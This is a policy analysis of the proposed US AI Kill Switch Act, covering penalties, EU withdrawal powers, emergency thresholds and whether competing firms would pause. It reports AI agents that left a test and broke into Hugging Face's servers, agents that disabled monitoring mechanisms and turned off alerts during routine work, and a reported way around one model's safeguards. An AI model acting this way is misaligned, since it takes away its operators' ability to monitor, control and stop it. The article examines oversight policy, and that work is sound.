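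**Penalties.** Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company just above the revenue limit earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. One that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and might decide to pay the fine instead of complying. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to take such a company to court.

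### Would it have covered these incidents?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may not cover the breach, because the breach began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the bill's exemption for red-teaming does not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" and an agent inside another company's servers has left any such environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

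The October cases fit better, even though they did far less damage, because the agents were doing ordinary work when they disabled or removed a monitoring mechanism. OpenAI would probably have had to report the incidents, and the secretary could have ordered some response, though a full shutdown would be hard to call proportionate. The law was prompted by a break-in at another company, but it might apply more clearly to the October cases than to that break-in. Congress could fix this by ending the exemption when a system gets out of the test.

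The reporting deadline is also long for incidents of this kind. If the alert of 27 June had counted as reportable, OpenAI could have reported it as late as 12 July, when its agents were already inside Hugging Face.

### The arguments over the bill

The government has shut down a frontier model once, without a law designed for it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

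*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an article in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that this exposed enormous government power with no coherent rules for using it. His criticism is probably the best argument for the bill. Without the bill, officials could still use export controls in an emergency, and companies would have to guess what might trigger them. The bill would list the triggers and provide an appeal, although it would leave the export-control power in place.

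Supporters also want to make sure the switch works. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI noted that no law guarantees companies can shut their systems down. OpenAI's experience supports the concern. After linking its agents to the breach, the company took nine days to find the last running version of the research models, and in August it was still developing tools to stop tests across the whole company.

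Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made a different argument in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Beall expects companies that can monitor and stop their agents to release them sooner and use them for higher-stakes work. He is presenting the delegation rule as a reason to support the bill. He may well be right, but then the bill could increase the amount of work that depends on AI systems, which would make using the switch more disruptive.

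CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s government plan for encryption with built-in access for officials. The comparison is only partly fair. Under the bill, the company would keep the switch and the government would send an order, so officials would not hold a key that somebody could steal. Companies that run models on their own servers can already turn them off. But a fast, reliable way to disable a widely used model would still attract attackers, wherever it was kept.

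TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the related problem that businesses could lose a model overnight. The most direct solution would be to require a tested backup, which the bill's drafters have considered but not made compulsory.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the fear of systems that resist control as science fiction. That position has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents turned off alerts in October. As far as anyone knows, those agents were not trying to escape a shutdown, but the case for the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't depend on that motive, because a company needs to be able to stop a malfunctioning agent whatever its aims.

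The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will be part of the majority's leadership.

### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission already has a similar power. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed it to require a company to restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web reports that outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing on the subject.

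Recalling a dangerous model from the European market could keep Europeans from using it while it continued to run in an American data centre. The American bill targets the running system, so it would be more useful against agents that were already causing harm. A recall is better suited to a model that has turned out to be unsafe to sell.

The European rules require companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models "without undue delay", which may well mean sooner than 15 days. It is unclear whether this duty applied to the July incident, because OpenAI says it never placed the main model behind the breach on the market. Both sets of rules were written mainly for products, but a company may be running its most capable model only in its own laboratory.

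### When is it an emergency?

RAND found that there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to AI. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff knew roughly what the agents were doing, but they later changed their minds about whether it mattered. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a clear threshold of ten deaths, but it would usually be reached too late. The bill also covers unintended goals, a category that could be met early but could include an agent that cheats on a routine task.

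The evidence needed to pause a test for an hour should be much weaker than the evidence needed to shut down a model used by millions of people, because a mistaken shutdown would do much more harm. A single threshold may therefore be the wrong thing to look for. OpenAI's planned tiers and the bill's graduated measures both reflect this reasoning. A weak alarm can justify a mild step, which gives people time to decide whether to take a stronger one.

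An open letter in 2026 called for people to build and test ways to slow AI development before they need them. The reason is the same as for practising with backups. OpenAI learned how long it would take to find every copy of a model only during the emergency, and might have learned this earlier from a drill. A test could also show whether the people on call have the authority to stop an expensive training run, or would spend the first half-hour looking for an executive to approve it.

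### Would a company that fears its rivals use the brakes?

A company may be able to stop its model and still not want to, partly because it would lose ground to competitors. Suppose an incident would do 30 units of harm, and an unnecessary pause would do 10 units of harm to a company that paused alone. That company should pause when it thinks the chance of an incident is above 25 per cent. If its rivals paused too, and the harm from an unnecessary pause fell to 2 units, the threshold would drop to about 6 per cent. When companies put the chance between 6 and 25 per cent, they might all prefer a joint pause, but none would pause alone.

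A shutdown order under H.R. 9917 would not solve this, because it would apply only to the company that had the incident. It could make companies less willing to look for problems, if finding one meant stopping while other companies continued. That is a reason for outsiders to monitor companies as well as having the power to order shutdowns.

The best evidence that a company will slow down even when it has plenty of rivals also comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. That run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI said the safety work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

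But OpenAI did this after a public breach, and smaller training runs continued. It also had another reason to stop, because it had concluded that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. On 27 June there was no public pressure, a pause would have been a minor setback, and staff advised against pausing. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the staff were thinking about competitors. They may just have seen an odd result in a test that was meant to produce odd results.

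A company can test its shutdown procedure without giving up much of its lead. It could stop one small training run without warning, time how long that takes, search for copies that are still running, and restart from a checkpoint. The test might delay its work by a day. It would remove the common excuse that nobody knows how long a restart would take, but it would not prove that the company would stop its most important run when a rival was close behind.
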